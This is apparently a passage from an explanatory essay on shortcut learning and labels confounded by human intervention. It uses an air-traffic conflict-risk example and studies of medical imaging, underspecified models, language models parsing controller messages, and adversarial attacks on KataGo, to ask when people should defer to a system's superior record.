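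With rates this high, people would notice the problem within days. Real losses of separation are rare, so suppose the underlying risks are a thousand times smaller and 1,000 pairs pass through the crossing each month. Before the tool, controllers would have had about one loss there every 83 years. With it, they would have one every ten months, which is the same hundredfold increase. But people could easily attribute a single loss in the first year to bad luck.

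### Three low scores

The tool gives every pair of aircraft at the crossing a score of 0.1%, whatever they are doing. But a controller sees one pair at a time and can usually find something on the screen that would explain the score.

The two jets from the earlier calculation are again at flight level 350 and 480 knots, with A 40 miles short of the crossing point, but B is now 48.5 miles short of it instead of 44. If nothing changes, they will pass 6.0 miles apart, which is more than the required 5, so the low score agrees with the geometry. The controller might add that crews hold their speed well in the cruise. But if a tailwind gives B another 20 knots, they will pass 4.7 miles apart. Controllers used to give pairs like this extra room, so the archive contains very few cases in which the margin shrank and no one had intervened.

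In another pair, an arriving aircraft is cleared to descend through the level of a jet crossing ahead of it. The controller correctly remembers that arrivals on this route nearly always level off above the crossing traffic, and takes the score as confirmation. But those arrivals levelled off because a controller stopped their descent, and this one will keep descending unless someone stops it too.

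The hardest case is the original pair, with B 44 miles short and a closest distance of 2.8 miles at the same level, because the score contradicts a simple projection. A controller who trusts the tool might suppose that it has learned something about the flight, for instance that B usually turns towards its destination before it reaches the crossing. She could look at past tracks of the same flight and find the turn day after day, but if the tracks didn't include instructions, she couldn't see from them that her colleagues had ordered it.

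Most of these decisions also turn out well. Even at the crossing, 80% of pairs stay separated without intervention. If a controller follows the tool's advice and leaves ten of these pairs alone, about eight will pass without trouble, and each of those looks like evidence that the tool works.

### Instructions are usually missing from the data

The example depends on a tool that learns from tracks without knowing what controllers said, which is normal in research. Renkhoff notes in *Identifying Potential Conflicts and Corresponding Resolutions in the Upper Airspace* that traffic datasets typically leave out *clearances*, the permissions and instructions that controllers give to pilots. The tracks that Chai and colleagues used around Incheon also lacked clearances.

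A model that predicts an aircraft's path from its past track can learn the instructions controllers usually give without receiving them. *Integrating spoken instructions into flight trajectory prediction to optimize automation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared such models with one that also received the text of the controller's latest instruction, using nine days of Chinese traffic from February 2021. For predictions five minutes ahead, the best track-only model was off by 1.55 nautical miles on average, and adding the instruction reduced this to 1.22. For predictions twenty seconds ahead, adding the instruction made almost no difference, partly because some pilots hadn't started to comply.

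The individual cases in that study are more informative than the averages. In one, a controller told an aircraft to climb to 10,400 metres, and the track-only model predicted a climb to only about 10,100 metres. In another, the model predicted that an aircraft would move sideways off its route but got the distance wrong. The model had evidently learned from old tracks what aircraft in such positions tend to do next, which includes following a controller's instructions. Its forecasts therefore include a typical intervention, whether or not a controller is about to intervene.

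This matters when the forecast is used to estimate risk. In *FlowATC*, Petit, Torun and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 1.15 million short stretches of track from the San Francisco Bay Area. The model generates many possible paths for an aircraft over about the next two minutes, and they suggest using the resulting map of likely positions to help estimate conflict risk. They acknowledge that controllers' instructions can't be observed in the tracks. They deliberately keep each aircraft's absolute position among the inputs so that the model can learn local structure, such as where aircraft are on final approach. Where routes branch, the model's predictions closely match the mix of manoeuvres that aircraft flew.

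That helps in predicting traffic. But if controllers had always turned one of two aircraft before a certain crossing, the generated paths would include the turn, and a conflict probability calculated from them would be low. Petit and colleagues did not test for this, and their results don't show that it happens. Their model does have the two features the example requires, information about location and forecasts that include past interventions.

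### How researchers work around the gap

Testing conflict detection software on recorded traffic runs into the same difficulty, because controllers have already removed most of the conflicts. *Aircraft conflict detection methods* (Julião, 2022) compares the routes airlines filed for a three-hour period with the tracks aircraft flew. It defines an encounter as two aircraft coming within 25 nautical miles and 5,000 feet of each other. The aircraft came within 5 miles of each other horizontally in 21.7% of encounters in the filed plans and 14.0% in the flown tracks.

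Controllers probably account for much of that gap, but the comparison can't show how much. The flown data covered only about two-thirds as many aircraft, and flights also leave their filed routes for other reasons, such as to take a shorter path. Not all of these encounters were dangerous, since the aircraft may have been far enough apart in height.

Julião then tried to undo the controllers' work by shifting each flight by up to an hour, so that aircraft that had not met in reality would meet. Random shifts raised the share of encounters within 5 miles to 17.3%, and squeezing all the departures closer together raised it to only 15.1%. The best result, 19.3%, came from a *genetic algorithm*, which starts with several random lists of time shifts, keeps those that make the traffic most similar to the filed plans, and repeatedly mixes and alters them. Its measure of similarity included the share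 of close encounters, so it reached 19.3% partly because it was selecting for that figure.

Time shifting also leaves every turn in place. A track that bends to avoid an aircraft at 10:00 still bends when the flight moves to 10:40, though the other aircraft is no longer there. In the thesis, encounters between two aircraft in level flight made up 42% of the total in the filed plans, 25% in the flown tracks, and 24% after the genetic algorithm ran. At the constructed crossing, shifting the tracks would bring back some of the missing losses, but any aircraft that a controller had steered away from the crossing would still miss it.

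Data that include controllers' instructions allow a more direct approach. Renkhoff used 13 weeks of Swedish traffic from 2016 and 2017, a rare public dataset that records clearances alongside tracks. The method finds turns and level changes that followed a matching clearance, then projects where the aircraft would have gone without the manoeuvre. For a turn, the projection runs straight to the next point on the flight plan at the same speed and height. For a level change, it follows the path the aircraft flew but stays at the old level. If the projected aircraft comes within 10 nautical miles and 1,200 feet of another aircraft in the next ten minutes, and the real manoeuvre left more room, the case counts as a potential conflict that a controller resolved.

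Of 877 turns, 135 met the test, as did 3,720 of 12,382 level changes. In an archive of tracks alone, all of these would look like uneventful flights. The counts are rough. The horizontal threshold is twice the usual minimum, so many of the pairs might have stayed legally separated. An instruction that increased the distance between two aircraft may also have had another purpose. But Renkhoff points out that the method can miss conflicts in which both aircraft received instructions, because it projects only one aircraft's path and uses the other's actual path.

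### How realistic is the crossing?

Real controllers don't turn 99.5% of the pairs at any crossing. Durand and Granger (2011) explain in *Modeling the Controller's Conflict Detection Task Using Fast Time Simulation* that controllers detect many more potential conflicts than occur, because future positions are uncertain, and that few of these detected conflicts lead to a manoeuvre.

This doesn't make the tool's estimate correct, because the loss rate in the archive depends only on how many of the would-be losses controllers prevent. If they had turned aircraft in 199 of the 200 dangerous pairs at the crossing and left the 800 harmless ones alone, the archive would still contain one loss and the tool would still learn a rate of 0.1%.

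The less realistic figure is the 50% elsewhere, because controllers prevent nearly all losses of separation everywhere. Whether a real archive reverses the order of two places therefore depends on the small share of would-be losses that controllers miss at each. If one place is ten times more dangerous than another, the order reverses only if the share missed at the safer place is more than ten times the share missed at the more dangerous one. For example, it would reverse if controllers missed 1 in 10,000 at the crossing and 1 in 500 elsewhere. If they missed 1 in 2,000 elsewhere, the crossing would still look more dangerous than other places, but only twice as dangerous instead of ten times. Tracks alone don't reveal these shares, so nobody can tell from them whether a given crossing meets the condition.

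If controllers are even slightly more careful at dangerous places, a tool trained on the outcomes will make a milder error, understating the difference in risk between those places and others. If controllers are equally careful everywhere, the tool will rank the places correctly, but every score will still be far below the risk that would exist without controllers.

Pérez-Castán, Pérez Sanz and colleagues (2022) built a tool quite similar to the one in the example. In *Learning Assurance Analysis for Further Certification Process of Machine Learning Techniques*, they used past traffic in a Swiss sector to train a model to predict directly whether two aircraft would pass within 10 nautical miles and 1,000 feet. The data they used included latitude and longitude. The tool made two kinds of prediction, a yes-or-no answer and a distance. When both gave a warning, it was right 99.9% of the time,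 but requiring both missed 16% of the real cases.

To get enough close encounters for training, however, they changed the times at which aircraft entered the sector, which is another form of time shifting. No controller had seen the resulting encounters, so none had separated those pairs. This removes the most direct cause of the crossing error, but the tracks still included turns that controllers had ordered for other traffic. The "real" test cases were also simulated in this way, so the 99.9% doesn't show how the tool would perform with controllers acting on its warnings.

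Nobody appears to have documented the crossing error in a tool that controllers use. This is only weak evidence that the error would be rare, because there have been few chances for it to occur. The conflict detection software in service projects trajectories forward and doesn't learn risk from past outcomes. Pérez-Castán and colleagues rate their own tool at the lowest of the nine levels of technology readiness.

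## Why tests on held-out data miss the shortcut

The engineer would have tested the crossing tool on held-out data before it went into service, and it would have passed. The tool gives every pair of aircraft at the crossing a score of 0.1%, and about one pair in 1,000 lost separation there in the days of traffic she held back.

A held-out test can miss a shortcut for three reasons, each with a different remedy. The test data may contain the same spurious correlation as the training data, in which case engineers need data from a source where the correlation is broken. The cases in which the shortcut fails may be so rare that they barely change the average score, in which case engineers need many more of them. Or people's past actions may have changed the recorded answers, so that a wrong output counts as right, in which case engineers need new labels. An engineer who picks the wrong remedy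 can spend a lot of money and still get the same misleadingly good score.

### The test data share the correlation

In the calculation with two cues, the model did well on held-out cases because the shortcut cue was as reliable there as in training. Splitting one archive at random gives both parts the same correlations. To expose the shortcut, the engineer needs cases from a source where the cue no longer predicts the label.

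In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues tested networks that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a hospital network in Indiana. They measured performance by *AUC*, the chance that a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays scored 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

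The hospital was a confounder. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of X-rays carried the pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH, partly because Mount Sinai's patients were sicker and partly because its labelling was looser. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, using only the hospital, gives an AUC of 0.861. A second network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the X-rays, helped by the metal tokens that technicians place in the frame to mark left and right. When Zech and colleagues tested the pneumonia network on each hospital separately, its AUC fell from 0.931 on the combined test to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The network had trained on X-rays from both hospitals, but recognising the hospital helps only when the test set mixes them.

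They then varied the strength of the confounding. Each new training set included 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals, and 5% of all the patients had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on held-out X-rays | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
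| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The held-out score rose as the confounding grew stronger, so an engineer who chose a model by that score would have chosen the one that did worst on the Indiana X-rays. Only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, so the Indiana scores are uncertain by about 0.1 either way. The drop down the last column could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between the two columns in the confounded rows is too large to be explained that way.

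A more extreme case came in 2020, when several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. They had taken the X-rays with COVID-19 from one collection and those without it from another, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a network using 408 COVID-19 images, gathered mostly from journal figures and websites, and 112,120 NIH X-rays. They also built a second dataset entirely from images taken in the region of Valencia in Spain. They report that networks had AUCs above 0.99 on held-out images from the dataset they were trained on, but 0.76 and 0.70 on the other dataset.

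A drop like this doesn't prove that a network has learned a shortcut, since the task itself may differ between datasets. DeGrave and colleagues therefore tried simpler networks and a stricter definition of a positive case, but the drop remained. They also swapped the left-right markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The network's output for each image shifted toward the class its new marker came from, and the shift was far larger than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

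Their study also shows that testing on outside data can miss a shortcut. The position of the patient's shoulders differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so a network could use it as a shortcut and still do well on the outside test. So could a network that recognised a patient's sex, if more men than women had the disease in both places. New data expose a shortcut only if its correlation with the correct answer does not hold there, and somebody has to suspect the correlation before they can check.

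### Equal scores from different rules

The hospital shortcut raised the held-out score. Other shortcuts don't change it, so an engineer can't use the score to choose between a model that uses such a shortcut and one that doesn't. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models with about the same held-out score.

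Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard classifier of photographs, changing only the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the starting weights. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test pictures, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary pictures was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

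Copies can also differ in how far they rely on a particular shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model, to work out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers then tested them on sentences in which a pronoun might refer to someone named by profession, such as a doctor, and the wording settled the answer regardless of gender. For each profession, they measured how much the pronoun's gender changed a model's answer, and compared this with the share of women in that profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models, so some versions relied on the stereotype much more than others with nearly the same test score.

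A *stress test*, which uses inputs designed to probe one particular property, can tell such models apart. An easier first check is to train several copies and compare their answers. Pairs of the ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary pictures, but on 51% of pictures from ObjectNet, a collection that shows everyday objects in unusual settings. Agreement between copies, however, is only weak evidence that they have avoided the shortcut. If the training data clearly favour the shortcut, every copy will learn it, and fifty copies of the crossing tool would all give the crossing a score of 0.1%.

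Using a larger network and more training data helps, but only partly. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the test with 30 copies of a larger network that had first trained on about 300 million pictures. This network got 55.5% of the pixelated pictures right, and its copies disagreed on 25% of the ObjectNet pictures. But when the researchers altered the contrast of the pictures, the copies' scores still varied about twenty times as much as they did on ordinary pictures.

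Those networks are old, but more recent models still fail in the same way. In the 2026 experiments by Moya and colleagues on choosing hotels and by Tanaka and colleagues on choosing algorithms, models that scored well on held-out data did much worse once the shortcut stopped working. Neither experiment tested the largest current systems.

### The revealing cases are rare

If a correlation has exceptions, a held-out test will usually include some of them, but the average score can hide a model's errors on them. Suppose a *slice*, a subset of cases that share some property, makes up 1% of a test. A model that gets 99.5% of the other cases right and every case in the slice wrong will score 98.5%. It will score higher than a model that gets 98.4% right both inside and outside the slice.

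The cases where a shortcut fails form a slice of this kind. In the two-cue calculation, the shortcut cue was wrong in 20 of every 1,000 training cases, and the model got all 20 wrong. Its average accuracy was 98%, but its *worst-group accuracy*, its accuracy on the slice where it does worst, was 0%.

The remedy is to score the slice separately, but that takes a surprising number of cases. If the model fails on a fraction $f$ of the slice, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent cases is $(1-f)^n$. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, the engineer needs enough cases to bring this chance down to 5% for $f=0.001$:

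$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 2{,}995$$

For small failure rates, this is roughly $3/f$. If the engineer samples the whole archive at random and the slice is 1% of it, she needs a hundred times as many cases overall.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free cases in the slice | Cases overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 3,000,000 |

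These figures assume the model makes no mistakes in the slice. A single failure raises the 3,000 to about 4,700. In a test of 10,000 cases, only about 100 would come from the slice. Even if the model got all of them right, its failure rate there could still be 3%.

D'Amour and colleagues ran into this problem when they checked whether copies of a skin-condition classifier with the same overall accuracy differed in their accuracy on each skin type. For one of the darker types, the test set of about 4,000 images had only 109 examples, which they considered too few for a reliable answer.

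An engineer who deliberately chooses cases from the slice needs only 3,000 to learn what would take 300,000 sampled at random from the whole archive. The engineer has to know which slice to collect, though some methods search for slices nobody has thought of. The cases also have to be independent, because a hundred radar snapshots of each of 30 aircraft pairs would give little more information than 30 cases.

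Even this approach is impractical for very rare failures. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million requires about 3 million failure-free cases, which would take 250 years to collect at a crossing with 1,000 pairs a month.

### Past actions changed the labels

Scoring the crossing separately, even with more data, would not have exposed the tool's error there. One in ten pairs of aircraft in the archive met at the crossing, so such cases aren't rare, and the tool's 0.1% estimate for them matches the recorded rate. Testing on traffic from another sector might not expose the error either, because controllers there also pay most attention to the places they know to be dangerous.

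More records of the same kind would only make the engineer's estimate of the wrong quantity more precise. From one loss in 1,000 pairs, she can be 95% confident that the recorded rate lies between about 0.003% and 0.56%. With 1,000 losses in a million pairs, the range narrows to between 0.094% and 0.106%. The risk without a controller is still 20%, so a tool that gave the right answer would fail her test even more clearly.

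Medicine has a close parallel. In a pneumothorax, air gets between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often drain it through a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. Zech and colleagues warn that a network trained to detect the condition may learn to look for the tube, so it could miss untreated patients in an emergency department. They add that models relying on common medical practice may also do well at other hospitals, since those hospitals treat patients the same way. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer network that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions.

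In both medical cases, the doctors' actions left a trace in the input, but the label could still be correct. A researcher could cover the ink or use X-rays taken before treatment. At the crossing, the controllers changed the outcome, so the engineer needs a different label, one that records whether the pair would have lost separation if nobody had acted.

If the archive includes instructions, she can limit her count to the pairs that controllers left alone. There were five at the crossing and one lost separation, which happens to give the right rate of 20%. But with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5% to 72%. The method also works only because the example assumes that controllers couldn't tell dangerous pairs from harmless ones. Real controllers leave a pair alone because it looks safe, so the rate among those pairs would be too low.

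The alternative is to estimate the missing outcomes, for instance by projecting each aircraft's path from the moment before the instruction, as Renkhoff did with the Swiss data. If the projections were accurate, about 200 of the 1,000 pairs at the crossing would count as losses, and the tool would fail the test. Real projections have errors, but these don't depend on how hard the controllers were working.

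### A weak metric is a different fault

A good score can mislead even when the cases and labels are sound, because the scoring formula may treat serious and trivial mistakes alike. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, an August 2026 study by Chang, Pham and colleagues, reports this problem in air traffic control communication. The researchers gave eight language models 500 radio messages and asked them to extract the instruction and its details, such as the callsign, altitude and any condition.

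The usual measure is *F1*, which combines two proportions: how many of the extracted items are right, and how many of the right items the model extracted. It counts every item equally. Chang and colleagues instead gave each item a weight for how much a mistake would matter, based on aviation standards and ratings from 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India. An altitude has a weight of 1 and a radio frequency 0.4. If a model identifies the type of instruction but misses a share $q$ of the total weight, two possible scores are

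$$S_{\text{linear}}=1-q,\qquad S_{\text{geometric}}\approx10^{-5q}$$

In one example, a model turns "descend flight level 240" into "descend flight level 250". The linear score is 0.68, which looks like a fair attempt, but the geometric score is 0.02. The researchers prefer the geometric score because several correct minor details can't make up for a wrong altitude.

The best model without extra examples or training, GPT-5.4, scored 0.737 on F1 and 0.541 on the geometric measure. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, scored 0.308 and 0.109. These gaps depend partly on the 5 in the exponent, which comes from a small constant added to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. A milder constant would shrink the gaps, although the researchers report that the main rankings are stable. GPT-5.4 recovered every action and every required detail in only 44% of the messages, a simpler count that doesn't depend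 on the constant. Controllers' ratings of 200 outputs correlated more strongly with the geometric score (0.68) than with F1 (0.44).

In a second task, the models judged 1,000 constructed *readbacks*, in which a pilot repeats an instruction to confirm it. GPT-4o mini rated the danger too low in 46% of cases and Qwen-Plus in 5%, although the two had almost the same geometric score on the first task. Training a model with extra weight on the critical items improved its results but didn't eliminate the gap.

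These results show a weak metric, which is a different fault from a shortcut. The models gave wrong answers on the test messages, and F1 gave the serious errors too little weight, so scoring the same answers with a better formula reveals the problem. If a shortcut holds throughout a test, the model's answers there are right, and changing the formula can't reveal the shortcut. Chang and colleagues didn't examine which features the models relied on, so a model in their study might also have a shortcut, but their scores can't show it.

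*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness in measures that compare the wording of a model's instruction with a reference. The models were terse and shortened callsigns correctly, as controllers do, but gave the wrong instruction about half the time. An automated judge gave GPT-5.4, the best of them, 4.24 for its callsigns and 2.86 for correctness. A human rater's scores were about a point higher, so the judge may have underrated the models.

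### When the original score is a good guide

Models that score better on held-out data often do better on new data too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and tested them on held-out data and on data from changed sources. After the researchers rescaled both accuracies, the original test score accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the models' accuracy on a newly collected version of ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. For satellite images from later years, the figure was 98.4%. The pattern persisted when they changed the training set size, training time and settings.

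This is good evidence that improving a model on the original test is rarely wasted effort. It is weaker evidence of how well the model will do on new data, because accuracy often fell substantially there even when the order of the models barely changed. The finding is compatible with D'Amour and colleagues' results, because Miller and colleagues compared models that ranged from poor to excellent, while the fifty copies of ResNet-50 had nearly identical scores. Scores on the original test therefore help predict which of two models will do better on new data when they differ by ten points, but not when they differ by a tenth of a point.

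One exception to the pattern comes from medicine. Miller and colleagues tested models that look for tumours in tissue samples. Models with 95% accuracy on held-out samples scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a hospital they had not trained on. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Artificially varying the training images reduced the spread but didn't remove it.

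Even a perfect correlation between old and new scores would give little assurance that a model had judged the risk at the crossing correctly. A photograph of a dog shows a dog whoever took it, so a model's mistakes can be found by checking its answers against the labels in a new set of photographs. But whether two aircraft lost separation depends on what the controller did. If an engineer tested risk models on recorded traffic from other sectors, the models that did best on the original test might well do best again, because controllers had been preventing losses of separation in those sectors too.

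## Telling an error from hidden knowledge

A controller at the crossing sees two jets that look set to pass 2.8 miles apart at the same level, but her tool puts the risk at 0.1%. The low score might reflect *hidden knowledge*, a real and lasting regularity that the tool uses and people haven't recognised, which would be a reason to leave the jets alone. It might also reflect an *artefact*, a regularity that comes from how people collected the data or how the model processes them, in which case she should ignore the score and turn one of the aircraft. She has no time to re-examine the archive to find out which it is.

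### The argument for deferring

The case for trusting the tool rests on three premises:

1. The tool has a better record than the controller.
2. The tool and the controller disagree about this pair.
3. The controller can't see the grounds for the tool's answer.

The conclusion is that she should defer. She can't examine the grounds herself, so the record seems to be the only evidence about which of the two is right.

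This argument is better than it may look. Suppose the controller and the tool give yes-or-no answers on the same cases. When they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so the tool can have the better record only if it is right in more than half of their disagreements. If it does have the better record, a controller who always deferred to it would have made fewer mistakes on those cases than one who never did.

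People can also lose benefits by refusing to defer to a system. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it. If they always reject such proposals, they permanently give up much of what these systems could do for them.

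Suppose the tool and a controller have disagreed on 300 yes-or-no judgements, and the tool was actually right in 200. In 20 of the 300, the tool relied on a shortcut and was wrong every time. Always deferring to the tool gives 200 right answers, compared with 100 from always siding with the controller, but it gives the wrong answer in all 20 shortcut cases. If those 20 were real conflicts that the tool had missed and a controller resolved, the archive shows no loss of separation, and the tool appears to have been right in 220 cases.

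| Policy in the 300 disagreements | Truly right | Right according to the record |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the controller | 100 | 80 |
| Always follow the tool | 200 | 220 |
| Follow the tool except in the 20 shortcut cases | 220 | 200 |

The best policy appears worse in the record than deferring every time, so a manager who judged controllers by that record would discourage those who had spotted the problem.

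The argument wrongly applies the tool's average accuracy to the pair on the screen. The tool is right in two-thirds of disagreements overall, but it is right in 71% of the ordinary cases and none of the shortcut cases. Even though the controller can't see the tool's grounds, she may know something about which kind of case she is facing, such as that her colleagues have nearly always stepped in at this crossing.

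Such a warning sign can help even if it is quite crude. Suppose it appears in all 20 shortcut cases and 40 ordinary ones. The tool is right in about 29 of those 60 cases and the controller in about 31, so overruling the tool whenever the sign appears improves the results slightly. The benefit disappears if the sign appears in more than 46 ordinary cases.

Counting right answers also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose the 20 shortcut cases are conflicts that the tool missed, and every other mistake by the tool or the controller is an unnecessary instruction. Following the tool then leads to 20 missed conflicts and 80 unnecessary instructions, while following the controller leads to 200 unnecessary instructions. If a missed conflict is more than six times as bad as an unnecessary instruction, the controller should trust her own judgment, even though she is wrong twice as often as the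 tool.

### A superhuman program that amateurs can correct

In the board game Go, two players place stones to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every free point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. It won 97% of its games when KataGo ran at a setting that the researchers estimate is much stronger than the best human players.

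The attacker is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the ring is captured.

An amateur watching one of these games might think the ring is in danger. The amateur would be right, even though KataGo has a far better record, its estimate contradicts the amateur's, and nobody can see the grounds for that estimate on the screen.

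A human can exploit the flaw as well as see it. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then used the same strategy without computer help. The expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it for analysis, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the flaw before them.

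Fixing it has been hard. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had added positions with rings to its training, which stopped the original attacker, but a retrained attacker still won 56% of games against a version from May 2024, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move. The researchers then ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used for the defender, beat the final defender in 81% of games at a moderate search depth. Finally, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, which lost to the same kind of attack.

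Tseng and colleagues think the likely cause is *self-play*, in which a program learns by playing copies of itself. The copies share the program's blind spots, so they never exploit them. On this account, KataGo learned a way of judging whether a group is safe that works in games against itself but fails on rings. That would be a shortcut, but not a confounded one, since nothing suggests that a third factor produced the pattern.

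The example is a limited guide to everyday use because the attacker steers the game towards the flaw, which an ordinary opponent would seldom do. KataGo's record therefore remains a good reason to trust it in most games. Go players also soon find out who was right, because the stones come off the board, whereas a controller who turns an aircraft to be safe never finds out whether she needed to.

### Ideas that grandmasters could learn

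Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero also learned by self-play and reached superhuman strength at chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, asked whether it uses ideas that the best human players lack. They looked for patterns in its internal numbers that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it had considered and rejected. They kept a pattern only if a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and AlphaZero's games expressed it better than human games did.

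They then gave puzzles based on these patterns to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The players first solved some puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same patterns. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. All four improved, one from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12 and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Of the 13 patterns, results improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

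This is a small study with no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty and that the lesson may only have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. The study also counts an answer as correct when it matches AlphaZero's, so a player who had learned one of the program's mistakes would be marked correct. The scores therefore show only that grandmasters can learn to agree with AlphaZero.

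The positions themselves are better evidence that the ideas are sound. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moves it further forward, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This detour, which looks like a waste of time, lets White sacrifice the queen some moves later, because the pushed pawn has left Black's king exposed. The sacrifice leaves White better, but it would lose if the pawn had not moved. A strong enough player can check this by playing out both versions instead of taking AlphaZero's move on trust.

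One system can have both insights and blind spots. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, mentions evidence that small, deliberately chosen changes to a position may mislead AlphaZero too. So even when people learn a good idea from a program, that doesn't show that its other answers are right.

### Sex, diet and race in medical images

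Eye doctors can't normally tell a man's retina from a woman's. In 2018, researchers at Google reported that a network trained on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients could do so with an AUC of 0.97. Another group's network was right for 87% of held-out photographs and 79% of photographs from a different eye hospital. The drop suggests that some of what it had learned applied only to the original source, but most of its accuracy carried over. A doctor's treatment doesn't change the sex recorded on a patient's form, so the problem at the crossing can't arise here. The networks' success probably reflects hidden knowledge, although it isn't clear which differences in the eye they use.

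By contrast, researchers working with knee X-rays deliberately chose a task that nobody expects a knee to help with. They trained networks to predict from the X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer, and got AUCs of 0.63 and 0.73. They attribute this to traces in an X-ray of where and how it was taken and of who the patient is, all of which are associated with diet.

A network can easily predict patients' diets better than chance by identifying only their clinic. If 60 of 100 patients avoid beans at one clinic and 30 of 100 at another, a network that identifies only the clinic will predict who avoids beans with an AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.5 for chance.

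Race is harder to classify as an error or hidden knowledge. Networks can identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99, including at hospitals that supplied none of the training images, and radiologists can't do it at all. In the same study, body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the pattern of diseases with 0.61, so neither accounts for the result. Later work found that technical choices, such as how tightly the image frames the chest and how the software sets its contrast, influence the networks' predictions. Some of the signal may therefore come from differences in how hospitals X-ray different patients and some from the body, but nobody has cleanly separated the two.

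Even a signal that came entirely from the body could lead to a shortcut. Doctors may diagnose a disease less often in one group of patients because those patients have less access to care. A network trained on those diagnoses could learn to miss the disease in that group too, if it could recognise the group from that signal.

### Predictive features can still be artefacts

The argument over what networks detect began with pictures altered to fool them. A network that correctly labels a photograph of a panda can label it a gibbon after a change too slight for people to notice. Many researchers took such errors as a sign that networks rely on noise.

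An experiment challenged that view. Researchers trained one network normally and then altered pictures so that it misclassified them. They labeled each altered picture with the network's wrong answer, so a picture that people would call a panda was labeled "gibbon". They then trained a second network on only these pictures. Almost every label in its training set looked wrong to a person, yet it reliably labeled ordinary pictures correctly.

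The researchers concluded that the changes people can't see carry information about what a picture shows, and that ordinary pictures also contain this information. A second experiment supported this conclusion: networks trained on pictures with this information removed were harder to fool, but less accurate on ordinary pictures.

Critics objected that the wrong labels had come from a network trained on correct ones, so those labels could have passed its knowledge to the second network. The researchers accepted this but replied that only the features people can't see could have carried that knowledge. The reply seems right, but it shows only that the features are predictive, not that they are properties of pandas.

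A feature can be systematic and useful and still be an artefact. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, because its motion squeezes the sound waves ahead of it and stretches those behind. A listener who didn't know this might conclude that the horn itself had changed. Once people understood the effect, they could use it to measure speed.

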